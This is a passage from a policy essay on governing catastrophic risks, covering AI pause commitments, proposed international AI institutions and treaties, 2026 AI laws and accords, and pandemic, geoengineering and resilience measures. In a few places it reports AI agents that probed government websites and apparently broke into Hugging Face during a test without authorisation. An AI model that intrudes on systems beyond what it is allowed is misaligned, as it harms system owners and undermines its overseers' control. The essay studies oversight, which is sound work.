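In its original safety policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind the danger of its models. The company dropped that promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

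That reasoning is understandable for one company but works badly as a general rule. Suppose three developers adopt it and regard six months as a significant lead. If the leader is nine months ahead, it can pause for three months. If it is two months ahead, nobody pauses, however dangerous the models have become. The rule gives the least protection in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

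In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* notes that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed. Nvidia sells chips to the competing companies, so slower development could reduce its sales.

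Companies do sometimes hold back voluntarily. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September after its agents had probed American government websites, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned release of a new model after internal safety tests. OpenAI was dealing with failures of its own systems under public scrutiny, which is a weaker test of restraint than a pause before anything has gone wrong. Still, its decisions show that competition doesn't rule out every costly precaution.

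Calls for a slower pace may also serve those who make them, because a slowdown could protect the leading companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that shut out competitors. An agreement among rivals to slow down could also break competition law unless a government approved it. Independent checks would help with both problems, since a company's motives matter less if outsiders can examine the evidence.

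### Four institutions and two stricter designs

Ho and colleagues described four international institutions for advanced AI, each modelled on existing bodies. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, but they discussed intrusive oversight as well as arrangements that would suit the companies. The last two rows of the table cover stricter designs, which would involve inspecting computing power or pausing dangerous projects.

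| Proposal | Who joins | What it checks | What triggers action | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific commission | Governments, with independent experts | Research on AI's opportunities and risks | Nothing automatic; governments read its findings and decide | Thin research, fast change, political pressure |
| Standards body | Governments, perhaps with companies and civil society | National rules and their enforcement, possibly data centres | A state misses the standard and loses market access | Standards arrive late; leading states stay out |
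| Shared-access collaborative | Governments, companies and aid programmes | Whether members accept safety rules and peaceful use | A member breaks the terms and loses access | Dangerous abilities spread with useful ones |
| Safety project | Willing governments, companies and research groups at first | Models that developers open to its researchers | Nothing automatic; it publishes safety methods | Developers refuse access; companies lose safety staff |
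| Nuclear-style inspection | States that hold many AI chips | Chips, data centres and large training runs | Chips go missing or a state refuses a visit | Lawful and banned work look alike; models escape by copying |
| Conditional treaty | At least the United States and China | Models above a threshold, and their developers' security and management | Safety institutes find an unacceptable risk, and states order a pause | Tests are unreliable; states must restrain their own companies |

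The scientific commission would do for AI what the IPCC does for climate, but with much less research to work with. Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists drew on 14,000 papers for a recent IPCC assessment, whereas little research existed on the risks of advanced AI when they wrote. Speed is also a problem. The IPCC's sixth assessment took eight years, and if training costs fall tenfold every two years, they fall 10,000-fold in that time. Ho and colleagues thought a smaller and less formal panel might work better.

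Trager and colleagues propose an international standards body that would certify states instead of companies. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, much as countries can keep out aircraft from places with inadequate safety oversight. This resembles Nordhaus's carbon club, except that the sellers would have more bargaining power than the buyers. A carbon club threatens to stop buying ordinary goods that it could get elsewhere, whereas a group of AI importers would threaten to stop buying the best models, which might hurt its own businesses more than the seller. The threat would be more credible if the group included a country that makes the chips or the leading models.

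A shared-access collaborative would buy or build AI for countries that can't afford to develop it, much as Gavi, an international partnership, supplies vaccines. It could also offer access as a reward to states that accept safety rules, but this reward has lost value since 2023 because countries can now download capable models for free. Ho and colleagues doubted that access alone would help poor countries much, since they would also need training and infrastructure. Protective uses are more promising, such as giving experts early access so they can fix software vulnerabilities before attackers find them.

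The safety project would bring researchers together on the scale of CERN, since safety research is partly a best-shot good. Some of its work, such as designing evaluations, requires only a customer's access to a model. Studying a model's inner workings requires the model itself, but an older one may be enough, and a developer would risk less by sharing it. Of the four institutions, this one depends least on states trusting each other, but nobody would have to use its methods.

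### How far nuclear inspection is a guide

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that do not have nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material. Inspectors compare these accounts with what they find, fit seals and cameras, and take samples. They look for the loss of a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. If the agency's board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto penalties.

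An AI inspectorate could count chips in a similar way. Suppose the world has 20 million chips of the kind used in the table of thresholds. A secret training run of 10²⁶ operations would need 32,000 of them for 90 days, or 0.16% of the total. A secret run of 10²⁵ operations would need 0.016% for the same period. Inspectors would therefore need a very accurate register, although they could concentrate on large shipments and unexplained demand for electricity.

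The analogy with nuclear inspection is weaker inside a data centre. Enriched uranium has few civilian uses, whereas a company can switch the same chips from serving customers to training a prohibited model within a day. Inspectors would have to see what the chips were doing without learning trade or military secrets. Engineers have proposed chips that record their own location and activity, but Scholefield and colleagues say these methods need more research and might require owners to modify or replace existing hardware. Inventory checks also wouldn't reveal the theft of a model, because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place.

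An AI treaty would also face different politics from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep their nuclear weapons for the time being and asked the others not to acquire them. An AI treaty would have to begin by restraining the states that lead in AI. The IAEA also cannot guarantee that it will stop a determined state. North Korea withdrew from the treaty and later tested nuclear weapons. The IAEA's lesser-known safety reviews may transfer to AI more easily. Its experts visit nuclear plants, read procedures and interview staff about whether safety takes priority. Auditors could do the same at an AI company without first working out how to measure models.

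Export controls both help and hinder the use of chips for AI oversight. To enforce its limits on sales of advanced chips to China, the United States has to track where the chips go. But the limits also give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain, which foreign inspectors could not see. The World Internet Conference criticises such controls for reducing opportunities for cooperation. It favours a framework centred on the UN and promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization that China has proposed. The United States and China would probably each prefer the arrangement that gives them more influence.

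### A treaty with a power to pause

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would allow development of a frontier model to continue only if safety institutes were convinced that its risk was acceptable. Otherwise, governments would have to make the developer pause. The institutes would set a computing threshold, and a developer above it would have to admit auditors at intervals during training. Public institutes would examine the model, with access to its inner workings, while accredited private auditors would check security and management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power each one used. The rules would ideally cover military as well as civilian models.

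Other proposals go further, such as Bilge's treaty, which would ban using more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model. Some models already in public use have probably passed that level. Such a ban would now require countries to give up existing capabilities, which is much harder to negotiate than a limit on future ones.

The main weakness of the conditional treaty is the decision to pause. A safety institute may be allowed to examine sensitive models only in its own country, so American and Chinese officials would each judge their own country's companies and suspect the other side of leniency. China also has no single safety institute, although researchers have identified five organisations that share the work. Scholefield and colleagues suggest international inspectors because they could reduce the suspicion. But the inspectors would face the same reluctance to accuse that has left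 the chemical weapons treaty's short-notice inspections unused.

Verification can begin without new chips. Scholefield and colleagues rank the methods from most to least feasible: tracking through customs and financial records, satellites and other remote sensing, inspections, and hardware built into chips. A treaty could start with the more feasible methods and a high threshold. This would catch the largest projects, but not a smaller group that had copied a model or found a cheap way to train one.

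Some researchers consider any treaty unrealistic for now and would instead strengthen the existing network of overlapping institutions and agreements. Others favour a framework convention, in which states agree on general aims and add detailed protocols later. States took that route on climate, adopting a convention in 1992, but the first protocol with emission limits did not take effect until 2005. AI developers have gone through several generations of models in far less time.

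### What exists in December 2026

Governments now have two main scientific assessments of AI. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Bengio, first appeared in January 2025 with contributions from 33 countries and concentrates on the risks of advanced AI. The UN panel covers a wider range of subjects, including jobs, culture and human rights. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The panel warned in its preliminary report in July that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

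The UN's AI panel needs governments' confidence without letting them shape its findings. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* calls this balance fragile and warns that institutions lose their authority when they lose it. The panel's work informs the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting first held in Geneva in July, but neither body can inspect a company or order a pause. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) describes how diplomats are preparing for the second meeting.

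| Instrument | Who must act | What anyone checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU | The European Commission can demand documents and test models | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for those earning over $500 million | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
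| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Six companies that volunteered | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No formal penalty |
| Paris Call | Governments and companies that volunteered | Independent evaluations, with non-sensitive results in a public collection | No penalty |

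The EU has the strongest powers. The Commission gained them over general-purpose models in August 2026, and it could fine a company with a yearly turnover of $20 billion up to $600 million. A $1 million fine in California would equal about 26 minutes of that company's revenue. But the EU's rules mainly cover models that companies put on the European market, and exempt military uses. California also asks large developers to assess the dangers of models they use internally, which matters because the July break-in happened during a test.

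Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) object in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that neither the EU's law nor the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI directly confronts the risk of human extinction. The convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's law, however, calls for developers of the most capable models to assess the risks of loss of control and of help with biological weapons.

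Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to act on AI risk. They combine the right to life with the precautionary principle, under which states should not wait for full scientific certainty before preventing serious and irreversible harm. Courts would probably accept this duty less readily than a duty to protect the climate, because the science of warming is settled and lawyers disagree about the precautionary principle's exact legal force. The argument may be more useful in national courts than in negotiations between rival powers.

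The American federal government has relied mainly on voluntary measures. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to review frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". They promised controls against hacking and biological and chemical threats, and said an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee would check those controls.

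On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed that each company would hire its auditor by the end of December and that minimum standards for internal controls would be due by the end of January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors may therefore start before they have agreed standards to audit against. The accord could gain some legal force indirectly, because the FTC is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices and could treat a broken public promise about safety as deception.

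The Paris Call, which President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November, has a wider group of supporters. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), developers promised to disclose known risks, give qualified outside evaluators access and build in ways to shut systems down. Governments promised protected channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for harm across borders. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but that the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked enforcement power. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's statement gave no timetable or system of sanctions.

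The first six governments to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The US Treasury Secretary attended, but China was not on the published list of participants. By late November, 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders had signed. Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the principles before selling in a market, which would make the call something like the certification scheme. A bloc with a market as large as the EU's could probably enforce this requirement more easily than a small country could.

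Diplomatic interest has grown quickly since the summer's incidents. The UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill says in Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that 135 countries mentioned AI at the General Assembly in September, up from about 50 in 2025. The summit in Barbados on 23 November did not aim to negotiate rules. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres used it to warn of a race to the bottom on safety standards and to ask states to establish a framework with independent oversight by next year. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it. Separately, the United States and China have agreed on a channel for AI incidents.

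### Where AI resembles climate

AI governance most closely resembles climate governance in its commercial incentives. An AI company that delays a model bears the losses from the delay, while the whole world shares the gain in safety, just as a country pays for its own emission cuts. Rivalry makes restraint even harder for AI. A country's neighbours benefit from its emission cuts and lose little, but when an AI developer pauses, its competitors can take its customers and a rival state may gain a military advantage.

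An agreement on frontier AI training could begin with perhaps a dozen companies and two governments, whereas a climate agreement has to change how billions of people travel, eat and heat their homes. It would not have to take away the AI tools that people already use. The Montreal Protocol is a better precedent than the Paris Agreement because it dealt with a few dozen CFC factories. But DuPont could sell a profitable substitute for CFCs, and AI companies have no safer product that earns more than a frontier model. Governments would have to create the incentive themselves, for example by making market access depend on passing an audit.

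AI also changes much faster than the climate. The Paris Agreement's five-year cycle is slow even for climate policy, and the cost of a given AI capability could fall more than 300-fold in that time. As costs fall, more developers could build it, and the problem starts to resemble biology, where there are many small laboratories to watch. An agreement on chips would therefore be most useful in the next few years, while frontier training still needs large, visible sites.

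The gradual loss of human influence is the AI risk that most resembles climate change. It would come from lawful choices by millions of firms, officials and customers, each with a sensible reason to rely on AI a little more. Counting chips and auditing a dozen developers would do little to prevent it. Governments would have to decide which tasks must stay in human hands, such as judging criminal cases or commanding soldiers, and accept doing them more slowly than a rival that had automated them.

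## Warning time, emergency response and survival

Carbon prices, laboratory inspections and AI safety tests all aim to stop a catastrophe from starting. When they fail, the outcome depends on how quickly people respond and on how many could survive without help. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and recover if it does. A risk causes extinction only if it gets through all three layers:

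p = c × g × e

Here p is the chance that the risk causes extinction in a given period, and c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe in that period. g is the chance that this catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. If c, g and e are each 10%, p is 0.1%.

Halving any one factor halves the result, as in the formula of Liu and colleagues, but cutting different factors by the same number of percentage points has different effects. Suppose c is 50%, g is 10% and e is 2%, so p is again 0.1%. Cutting c by five percentage points lowers p only to 0.09%, while cutting g by five points lowers it to 0.05%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise governments to ask which factor they can halve the most times for a given amount of money.

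Diminishing returns usually favour spending on all three layers. Suppose the first halving of any factor costs $1 billion, and a second halving of the same factor costs $2 billion because the cheapest measures are already in place. A government with $3 billion could halve one factor twice, cutting p from 0.1% to 0.025%, or halve each of the three factors once, cutting it to 0.0125%. With $1 billion, it could pay for only one halving.

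In the interview *Owen Cotton-Barratt on epistemic systems & layers of defence* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Cotton-Barratt said that if people had worked hard to keep dangerous organisms away from terrorists but had never looked for technology that could slow an engineered pandemic, looking for it might bring easy gains.

The advice to spread spending across layers of defence fails when one layer is almost useless. A large asteroid impact would almost certainly cause global damage, so g is close to 100%. Even an expensive programme that cut g to 95% would reduce p by only a twentieth. Governments would do better to search for asteroids, learn to deflect them, and secure food supplies.

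The layers also affect one another. Travel restrictions may slow an epidemic but also delay research on a treatment. A war between great powers could weaken all three layers at once. If it doubled each factor from 10% to 20%, p would rise eightfold to 0.8%.

Nobody can measure e, and the estimates vary enormously. In the interview, Cotton-Barratt thought the chance that a collapsed society would go extinct might be more than 10% or less than 0.1%. He was more confident that killing everyone is difficult. For example, a disease that kills 10% of the people it infects can't kill more than 10% of humanity, even if everyone catches it.

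### Decades, weeks or hours

The time available to respond to a catastrophe depends on how it grows. Some catastrophes, such as an asteroid impact, are global almost at once. Others grow in one or two huge steps, as when a false alarm leads a few officers to launch hundreds of missiles. An epidemic grows in many small steps, so there are more chances to stop it. For this last kind, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend detecting the damage early, keeping people and plans ready to act quickly, and making sure the catastrophe can't disable the plan.

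| | Time to respond | Who has to be able to act without a fresh vote |
|---|---|---|
| Warming | Decades | Almost nobody, because parliaments have time to debate and vote |
| Outbreak | Days to weeks | Health officials, under laws passed in advance |
| AI incident | Possibly hours | The operator on duty, or an automatic cut-off |

Emergency powers would do little to limit warming. A government that wants to cut emissions needs public consent for laws that last much longer than an emergency, and it has time to seek that consent.

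An outbreak leaves too little time to pass a new law. If cases double every five days, a parliament that debates for ten days faces four times as many cases when it votes. Legislators can decide beforehand what health officials may do, such as isolating patients or closing an airport, and for how long. Officials could abuse these powers, so time limits and later review by a court or parliament matter.

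An AI incident could be over before officials have met. A thief could copy a large model in under five hours, as the earlier calculation showed. Detection can also take longer than the incident. The break-in at Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A staff member who suspects such an attack needs advance permission to shut systems down, even if doing so causes heavy losses and the alarm might be false.

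American stock exchanges already halt trading automatically for 15 minutes if the main share index falls by 7%, except late in the day. An AI company could similarly set a system to cut off an agent that contacts a forbidden network. The hard part is choosing signals that appear early in an emergency but rarely in normal work, because staff who face daily false alarms will look for a way to disable the system.

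### Who may raise the alarm over an outbreak

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every state, give governments 48 hours to assess an urgent health event. If it might become an international emergency, they have another 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO). The WHO's Director-General can declare an emergency after consulting an expert committee, without a vote of member states and even if the affected country objects. The declaration leads only to recommendations, which governments may ignore.

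Covid-19 exposed weaknesses both in declaring an emergency and in responding to it. The expert committee could not agree when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020, and the Director-General declared an emergency on 30 January. If cases double every five days, a week's delay multiplies them by about 2.6. Many governments then did little until March, so they delayed the response longer than the committee had delayed the declaration.

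Member states amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. They added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. Each country must also name a national authority to carry out the regulations, and a new committee supports this work. The United States, which has the largest drug industry, rejected the amendments and is not bound by them. It also left the WHO in January 2026.

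### Samples in exchange for vaccines

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but no country can sign it yet. States must first finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which would govern how they share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences and what they receive in return. Under the main text, manufacturers that join the system would aim to offer the WHO 20% of the relevant vaccines, medicines and tests they make during a pandemic emergency. At least half of this share would be free.

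Poorer states tie early reporting to access to vaccines because a country that reports an outbreak can suffer heavy losses while others receive most of the benefit. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of Covid-19 on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. Richer countries had already bought most of the early vaccine supply. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples after a foreign company used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not have been able to afford. The dispute led to a separate WHO agreement on influenza in 2011, under which companies promise vaccines and other products in return for samples.

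Suppose that reporting an outbreak promptly costs a country $500 million in lost trade and tourism, while early containment saves it $300 million. The country loses $200 million by reporting. If reporting also guaranteed it vaccines worth $400 million, it would gain $200 million instead. Other countries might gain hundreds of times as much from the warning, so they could afford to pay for it.

Much of the dispute is about who may use genetic sequences. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want anonymous access, which would leave the WHO unable to tell which companies owed anything. The argument for open access is speed. Scientists in China published the Covid-19 virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna had designed its vaccine two days later. But fast access doesn't require anonymity.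 GISAID, a database that held millions of Covid-19 sequences, requires users to identify themselves and accept its terms. Registration would probably delay researchers very little, although a long negotiation over each company's contract could delay them much more.

The annex missed its first deadline, the Assembly of May 2026. The WHO said that delegates needed more time and could submit the text in May 2027 or to an earlier special session (statement reproduced in Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). In September, delegates were still discussing what a country must do when it detects a pathogen, which laboratories and databases would take part, and which pathogens the annex should cover (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). Although the WHO's Director-General had warned in July that the next pandemic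 would not wait, several delegations saw no reason to rush.

Cullinan (2026) reported in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that France's ambassador for global health joined the leadership of the talks in early November. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms that the target is still May 2027. Sixty states must then ratify the agreement, so it will probably not take effect before 2028. Until then, a government that discovers a new virus must report it under the regulations but has no general promise of vaccines in return.

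### A platform that states declined to create

In 2021, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an emergency platform for crises that spread across regions and sectors, such as pandemics, biological attacks, cyberattacks and climate disasters. He set out the details in 2023. The Secretary-General would have had standing authority to bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks and companies for a limited period. Governments would have agreed the procedure in advance, so they would not have had to spend time deciding who should meet once a crisis began.

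Some governments feared that this would shift power from member states to the Secretary-General. In the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, states supported his existing role in convening them during crises. They asked him to consider, in consultation with them, ways to strengthen the UN's response within existing powers, but did not give him the standing authority. He can still invite anyone to a meeting, so the practical loss may be modest, but the invited governments and companies have not committed to provide money, supplies or information.

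### The American and Chinese channel for AI incidents

Two governments can agree on an emergency contact more easily than all 193 UN members can. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House and Chinese accounts match on these points (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026; Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

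The channel could prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. If agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing would see an intrusion from the United States and might retaliate. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who pointed out that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. It also cites an investor's questions about what counts as an incident and who sits at each end of the line.

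Specialists disagree about the threshold for reporting an AI incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. Triolo's threshold would give earlier warning, but it could produce many minor reports and reveal weaknesses in companies' security. Chan's would produce fewer reports, but some would come too late to prevent the harm.

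Triolo adds that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The reporting deadlines in American state laws, described earlier, are too long for events that unfold in hours. California allows companies 24 hours to report even when lives are in immediate danger. Governments can't use a channel between capitals to warn each other while the company is still preparing its report.

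华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese article written before the November US-China talks on AI, listed three likely agenda items: defining what counts as a major risk, settling which incidents to report and how quickly, and opening the discussion to more countries. The article also called for consequences if a side failed to report.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. Beforehand, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he afterwards announced an understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Trump said he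 and Xi would also establish "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details or timetable. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November and were preparing for it through their existing trade talks.

Experience between nuclear powers suggests that the channel still needs clear reporting rules and people willing to answer. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that risked detonating a nuclear weapon, so duty officers knew what to report. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Technical staff who exchange test messages every week would probably be more reliable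 in a crisis than officials who need permission to answer.

### Cooling the planet quickly

Solar geoengineering is the only known climate response that could lower global temperatures within a year or so. The usual proposal is to spray sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms particles that reflect sunlight. The Pinatubo volcano did this in 1991 and cooled the world by about 0.5°C the following year. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a modest programme would cost about $2.25 billion a year on average over its first 15 years, which dozens of governments could afford. It would need a new kind of high-altitude aircraft, so a state would have to prepare for years before it could act quickly.

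A single state could therefore cool the whole planet. The economist Martin Weitzman called this a "free-driver" problem, the reverse of free riding. If one state wants 1°C of cooling and nine others want 0.2°C, the first can impose 1°C on them all. As under the best-shot rule described earlier, the largest effort sets the outcome, but here the other states may not want that outcome. Cooling could shift monsoon rains and slow the recovery of the ozone layer. It would also leave carbon dioxide in the air, which would keep acidifying the oceans.

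Suddenly stopping stratospheric aerosol injection would be more dangerous than starting it, because the particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two while the carbon dioxide remains. If a programme had been offsetting 1°C of warming, most of that warming would return within about a decade. This is several times faster than the present rate of 0.27°C per decade and would leave farmers and wildlife little time to adapt.

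Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that states could fairly easily avoid the rapid warming that would follow an interruption to solar geoengineering, because several of them could keep spare aircraft and would have months to restart. Their argument is persuasive for a technical failure or a change of government, but weaker for a catastrophe that disables many states together. In 2013, Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra described a "double catastrophe" in which a war or pandemic interrupts the programme and the survivors then face rapid warming.

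No treaty sets rules for a state that wants to begin solar geoengineering. A 1977 convention bans hostile changes to the environment, but it would not cover a programme with peaceful aims. Members of the UN biodiversity treaty called for restraint in 2010, but their decision is not binding, and the United States is not a member. At the UN Environment Assembly in 2024, governments could not agree even to set up an expert group.

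The usual approach to emergency powers is a poor guide to governing solar geoengineering. In an outbreak, officials need to act quickly, and they can lift most restrictions as soon as these prove unnecessary. But a hasty start to solar geoengineering commits later governments to continuing it or winding it down slowly. States would be wise to require broad agreement before anyone starts, and to prevent any one government from ending a large programme abruptly.

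### Food, communications and refuges

Some preparations are useful whatever causes the catastrophe. Food stocks are the clearest example, because an asteroid, a volcanic eruption, a nuclear war or several failed harvests could each cause hunger far from the original damage. World grain stocks equal roughly 30% of a year's consumption. China holds around half of the wheat and maize and might not export them in a crisis. Switzerland requires companies to hold several months' supply of basic foods, which they keep fresh by selling and replacing it in normal trade.

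Food reserves could cover a bad year but not the several years of poor harvests that might follow a nuclear war. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a research group, studies foods that need little sunlight or warmth, such as seaweed and sugar made from wood. Governments could test production on a small scale now for much less than the cost of storing years of grain. Governments would also need agreements that prevent export bans.

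Communications need a backup that won't fail for the same reason as the main system. When Facebook's network failed in October 2021, its engineers lost the internal tools they would have used to repair it, and some had trouble entering their buildings because the door system had failed too. Radio links, satellite phones and printed contact lists could help after a cyberattack, a solar storm or a war. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make the same point about plans, which people can't read during a power cut if the only copies are on a computer.

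The case for refuges is less certain. A sealed, self-sufficient community might escape a pandemic that travellers had carried everywhere else. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite Karim Jebari, who favours permanently staffed underground refuges, and Nick Beckstead, who expects them to add little because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already offer some protection. A refuge would protect people much less well from a human or artificial enemy that was searching for survivors. Islands with their own food and energy may be a better investment, because people would benefit from the farms and power stations even if no catastrophe came.

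## Keeping institutions committed across generations

In 2006, California bought three mobile hospitals, 2,400 ventilators and about 50 million protective masks in case of a pandemic. Five years later, the state was short of money and stopped paying to store and maintain them, which saved less than $6 million a year. Most of the equipment was gone or out of date when Covid-19 arrived. Grain reserves and secure laboratories also need money every year, often for decades before anyone can see their value.

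### Why commitments decay

People who are not yet born depend entirely on the goodwill of people alive today. *The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation*, a 2026 paper on environmental decisions, describes the present generation's power over later ones as one-sided, because later generations can neither take part in a decision nor hold anyone to account for it. Many voters care about their grandchildren, but the people of 2100 cannot vote out a minister who neglects their interests today.

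The costs of prevention usually come before the benefits. In Business News Wales' *Fairness Must Drive Seventh Carbon Budget Plans, MPs Tell Government*, British MPs warn that governments can't take public consent for climate policy for granted when people feel the costs early and unevenly, while the benefits arrive later or are harder to see.

Successful prevention is also invisible, since nobody knows who would have died in an outbreak that never happened. In a 2009 study of American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Yet each dollar spent on preparedness saved an estimated $15 in later damage.

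Finally, each government can undo the last one's work. Suppose a company is considering a £100 million factory for heat pumps. The factory would earn £120 million if the country's climate law survives and £60 million if a later government repeals it. A one-in-three chance of repeal is enough to reduce the expected profit to zero. An opposition party can therefore weaken a policy years before taking office by promising to end it.

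In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers John and MacAskill sort the causes of short-term politics into poor information, weak motivation and institutions that reward quick results. They write as longtermists, who hold that improving the distant future is a moral priority. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, uses the same three groups in its *Longtermist institutional reform report*, but is uncertain how strongly each cause affects policy and how much a remedy would change. That caution seems right, because the causes are hard to measure.

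### Leaving something for the next group

In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) designed a game in which selfishness harms only people who come later. Each generation of five players shared a pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20. If they took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next generation. If they took more, every later generation got nothing. Each generation had an 80% chance of being followed by another.

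When players decided individually, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10 units, but the pool still rarely lasted. Of 18 games that went on to a second generation, only four had a full pool to pass on. Two pools reached the third generation and none reached the fourth.

In another version, the players voted and everyone received the median of the five votes. All 20 pools survived until their games ended.

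A calculation shows why the voting rule made such a difference. If every cooperative player wants 10 units and every selfish player wants 20, one selfish player is enough to ruin the pool without a vote, so all five must cooperate. If each player cooperates with a probability of 68%, the pool has about a 15% chance of surviving. With a vote, three cooperators are enough, and the chance rises to 81%. Players also cooperated more when they could vote, perhaps because they no longer feared that others would make their restraint pointless. About 88% voted for a fair share, which raises the chance to 99%.

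Voting reliably preserved the shared pool only when it bound every player. Hauser and colleagues tested a partial version in which three players followed the median of their own votes and the other two took what they liked. In simulations based on the players' real choices, only 1.5% of pools survived 15 generations, compared with 84% under full voting. These figures imply survival rates of about 76% per generation for the partial vote and 99% for the full one. A rule with a 76% survival rate may look adequate at first, but it will almost certainly fail within 15 generations.

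Voting helped less when players had to give up more to preserve the pool. Each time the researchers lowered the safe limit by ten units, the chance that a generation preserved the pool fell by about 15 percentage points. Voting also depends on a generous majority, since three selfish players could vote to empty the pool.

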